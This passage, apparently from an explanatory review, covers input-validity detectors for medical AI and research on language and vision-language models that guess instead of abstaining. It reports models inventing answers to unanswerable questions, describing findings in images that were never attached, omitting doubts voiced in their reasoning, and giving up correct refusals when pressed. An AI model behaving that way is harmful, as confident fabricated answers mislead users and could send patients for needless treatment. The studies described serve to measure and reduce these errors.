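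The most relevant test for hospitals used 33 clinical samples of tumours absent from the training data, all misclassified by an existing clinical classifier. That classifier had given 14 of them a score above 0.9, its threshold for a confident diagnosis. The new detector separated the 33 samples from valid ones with an average AUROC of 97.6%. This shows that a detector can catch errors on real patients' samples that a confidence threshold misses, but the study can't show how often such errors occur because the researchers selected known failures.

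### When invalid inputs are rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 scans, 10 of which are invalid, and its detector catches nine of the invalid scans but also rejects 5% of the valid ones. About 500 of its 509 or so alarms would be false, so fewer than 2% would be correct.

Staff who see 50 false alarms for every real one may start to ignore the alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could reject only nine valid scans, or 0.09%. If it rejected 0.4% of valid scans, about the share of all hand X-rays that BoneXpert rejects, it would raise about 49 alarms, 18% of them correct. Benchmarks rarely report results at such strict thresholds, and a detector that does well when it is allowed to reject 5% of valid scans could miss many more invalid ones when it is allowed to reject only 0.09%.

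The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common unsuitable inputs are, which varies with where the detector is used. Valdes-Hernandez and colleagues removed more than 70% of the MRI scans they received from a hospital system before estimating brain age. If 7,000 of 10,000 files are unsuitable, a detector that catches 90% of them and rejects 5% of the rest raises 6,450 alarms, and almost 98% are correct. AUROC and FPR95 don't capture this effect, because neither depends on how common unsuitable inputs are.

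The time it takes to review a false alarm also matters. A person can tell in a second whether a picture shows a flower, so false alarms from a check for such images are quick to dismiss. Deciding whether a slightly blurred brain scan is good enough takes longer and may require a specialist.

### Input checks in medical products

Some products, such as BoneXpert, check their input images, but the free 16Bit application did not when Yi and colleagues tested it. In 2021, Young and colleagues noted that AI tools had already received approval for clinical use without published tests like theirs. They recommended that software first check whether an image is adequate and, if it is not, prompt the user to retake it or consult an expert.

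In October 2026, Alom and colleagues wrote that methylation classifiers were already in clinical use but still had no established way to flag samples unlike their training data.

Gutbrod and colleagues cite a 2022 technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which treats the ability to handle unexpected inputs as part of a system's trustworthiness. This goal is general, so a manufacturer would still have to decide which inputs to check for and how many valid scans it is acceptable to reject.

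## Language models that can say "I do not know"

A language model can decline to answer without the extra output or separate detector that a classifier or regressor needs, because it can always write "I do not know". A model that also accepts images could reply that a noise image shows no brain, but in practice language models often guess instead.

### Why guessing pays

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to imitate a huge collection of text, and post-training then makes its answers more useful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident false statements, or hallucinations, to both stages.

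In pretraining, errors come from facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because a model can't work out a birthday it has never seen. The share of facts that appear only once in the training text is a good estimate of the share that never appear at all. So if 20% of birthdays appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to invent at least 20% of them. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

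Post-training could teach a model to decline in such cases, but most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I do not know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that declines when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests. Nine used this grading, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for declining.

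Penalizing wrong answers can make guessing score worse than saying "I do not know". If a mistake loses c points, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 − 0.8c on average, which is negative once c exceeds 0.25. A penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. This is Chow's rule with a different scale of points, and loss functions that penalize declining to answer work similarly. Kalai and colleagues want popular tests to adopt such penalties and state the threshold in their instructions. They doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination would change much while the main ones still reward guessing.

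Their argument shows that the grading rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing results from the grading. It also assumes that every question has a correct answer. For a question about a noise image, a guess has no chance of earning the point, so even a tiny penalty for wrong answers would make declining the better choice. But a test of only valid images includes no such questions, just as a classifier's training set usually contains no noise.

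### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test that penalises mistakes. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, wrote the test's 6,000 difficult questions, which cover 42 topics including law, health and software. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and declining to answer scores 0, so a guess is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

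Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and unanswered questions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%, even though it got only 10% of all the questions wrong. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the correct answer.

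The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
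| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The setting can matter a lot. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was only 4%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so comparisons over time need care. Argon's rate is 4% on the new version, but it was 15% on the older one in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) also used the older version when it reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's models have improved greatly, but not steadily, because on the new version GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra.

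A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Two models with the same knowledge can also differ in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper on the original test, reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%.

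The grading method can also reverse a ranking, as follows from Kalai and colleagues' argument. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which together imply that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Opus would rank above Carbon if only correct answers counted, but it ranks below Carbon when each wrong answer subtracts a point.

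A model that often guesses can still lead the test if it knows enough. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, so it gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. If it had declined to answer the questions it got wrong, its score would have been 79.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a correct answer, so the test measures how models handle gaps in their knowledge. A question with no answer is more like a noise image. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask about something that nobody knows. Some are maths problems from which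 the researchers deleted everything except the last sentence, such as "How much did she spend?"

One study tested 20 models and measured how often each one declined to answer when it should have. Another model judged the replies and agreed with human judgements 88% of the time. The rates ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions about unknown facts to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made little difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters declining about equally often.

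Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning versions declined to answer 24% less often on average, and the drop extended to maths and science, the subjects their training emphasised. They often invented the missing information. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it declined unanswerable ones no more often, and sometimes less. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out.

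Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward favours definite answers. Their results for Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage, support this. The models abstained less often after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. This is better evidence for the effect of incentives than the grading argument alone, because it compares the same model before and after that stage.

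Both kinds of model also declined more often when the researchers' instructions described the situations in which a model should not answer, without many more needless refusals. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the internal values of reasoning models indicate whether a problem is solvable, even when the models answer an unsolvable one. If so, the models fail partly because they don't use this information when they reply, and a detector that reads the internal values might catch unsolvable problems that can't be identified from the reply.

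### What the option can guarantee

Kalai and colleagues dispute other researchers' claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They describe a system that answers questions from a fixed list, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I do not know" to everything else. It would never be wrong, but it would rarely be useful.

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) proved a more precise result in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. For certain arithmetic problems, any system that always answers, and accepts every equivalent wording, gives infinitely many wrong answers, however much time and memory it has. In one such problem, a patient must receive a fixed total dose from two treatments in the shortest time, so the faster treatment is the right choice. The question can describe each rate in many equivalent ways, including as a computer program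 that calculates its digits. If the digits calculated so far are the same for both rates, a system that always answers must at some point choose without knowing which rate is larger, and a later digit can prove it wrong.

A system that may say "I do not know" can avoid all of these errors. A theorem shows that there is such a system that, within a chosen time limit, either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or declines to answer. With enough time, it solves every problem in the collection except one, which has several correct answers. The theorem concerns what a program can compute. It doesn't show that training produces such a system, and it doesn't directly apply to noise images.

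### Missing and blank images

Vision-language models often answer questions about an image even when there is none. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about pictures in 20 subject areas without attaching the pictures. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, each described details of the missing picture without sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind researchers commonly use in tests, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

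The invented findings were often serious. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a brain MRI scan, a chest X-ray, a heart trace, a tissue slide and a skin photograph, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. The model reported diseases more often than normal results and refusals combined. If an image failed to upload, such a response could send a healthy patient for urgent treatment.

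Ordinary tests can miss this fault. Without the images, four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six popular tests, because the questions contained clues. A small model that read only text outscored radiologists on questions about chest X-rays. Software can detect a missing file without any AI, but not a noise image, because that file exists and has the right format.

Blank images cause similar errors. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) replaced photographs with black rectangles. In one example, the model replied that the image did not provide enough information, but when the request was reworded, it described a woman in a red and white plaid shirt at a sewing machine. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) used a blank placeholder in 60 questions from Italian medical examinations. The model mentioned the blank image in 35 of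 them but declined to answer only four to six, so detecting a fault and declining because of it are evidently separate abilities. When the researchers pressed the model, it gave up even those refusals.

Noise may be harder to recognise than an obviously wrong picture. In the chest X-ray tests from *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, described earlier, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer about half as many questions about noise as about a photograph of a cat.

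### Scans with the evidence removed

Models can decline to answer selectively, doing so much more often when the input is missing information. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on distinguishing two kinds of brain tumour on MRI, with "unsure" as an allowed answer. With complete scans, the model answered "unsure" in 3% of cases for one scan type and 9% for another. After the researchers removed slices, these rates rose to 73% and 90%. Explicitly telling the model to choose "unsure" when the evidence was insufficient raised them to 80% and 98%, and hardly changed the results on complete scans.

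In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers covered the main lesion in 200 skin images, and MedGemma-4B still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually a common skin cancer. When they asked it to describe the image first, it declined to give a diagnosis 72% of the time. But a user who doesn't know the image is faulty may have no reason to ask for a description.

The newest models also make such errors. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) digitally erased lesions and asked models whether they were present. Gemini 4 Argon still reported a lesion in 41% of these images, Claude Opus 5.5 in 54% and GPT-6 Astra in 59%. Argon often made errors about images despite its reluctance to guess at facts.

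The correct answer for these images was that there was no lesion, so they were not meaningless inputs. The editing or the surrounding tissue may also have misled the models, since Argon reported lesions in only 9% of images that had never contained one. Training on altered images reduced the rate for a small model from 42% to 10% and also made the model more accurate on images with real lesions. As with outlier exposure, a model that succeeds on one kind of altered image may still fail on another, such as noise.

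A separate detector can override the model's reply. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), Aya-Vision-32B received an unrelated photograph and a question about opacities near the right kidney. The model replied that the opacities appeared to be calcifications, and when asked to classify the photograph, it wrongly labelled it as related to the question. The detector rejected the photograph and replaced the reply with a statement that the model could not answer. It also caught a blank image by measuring that the pixels did not vary. Noise would pass that check because its pixels vary a great deal, so the detector needs other measurements to catch it.
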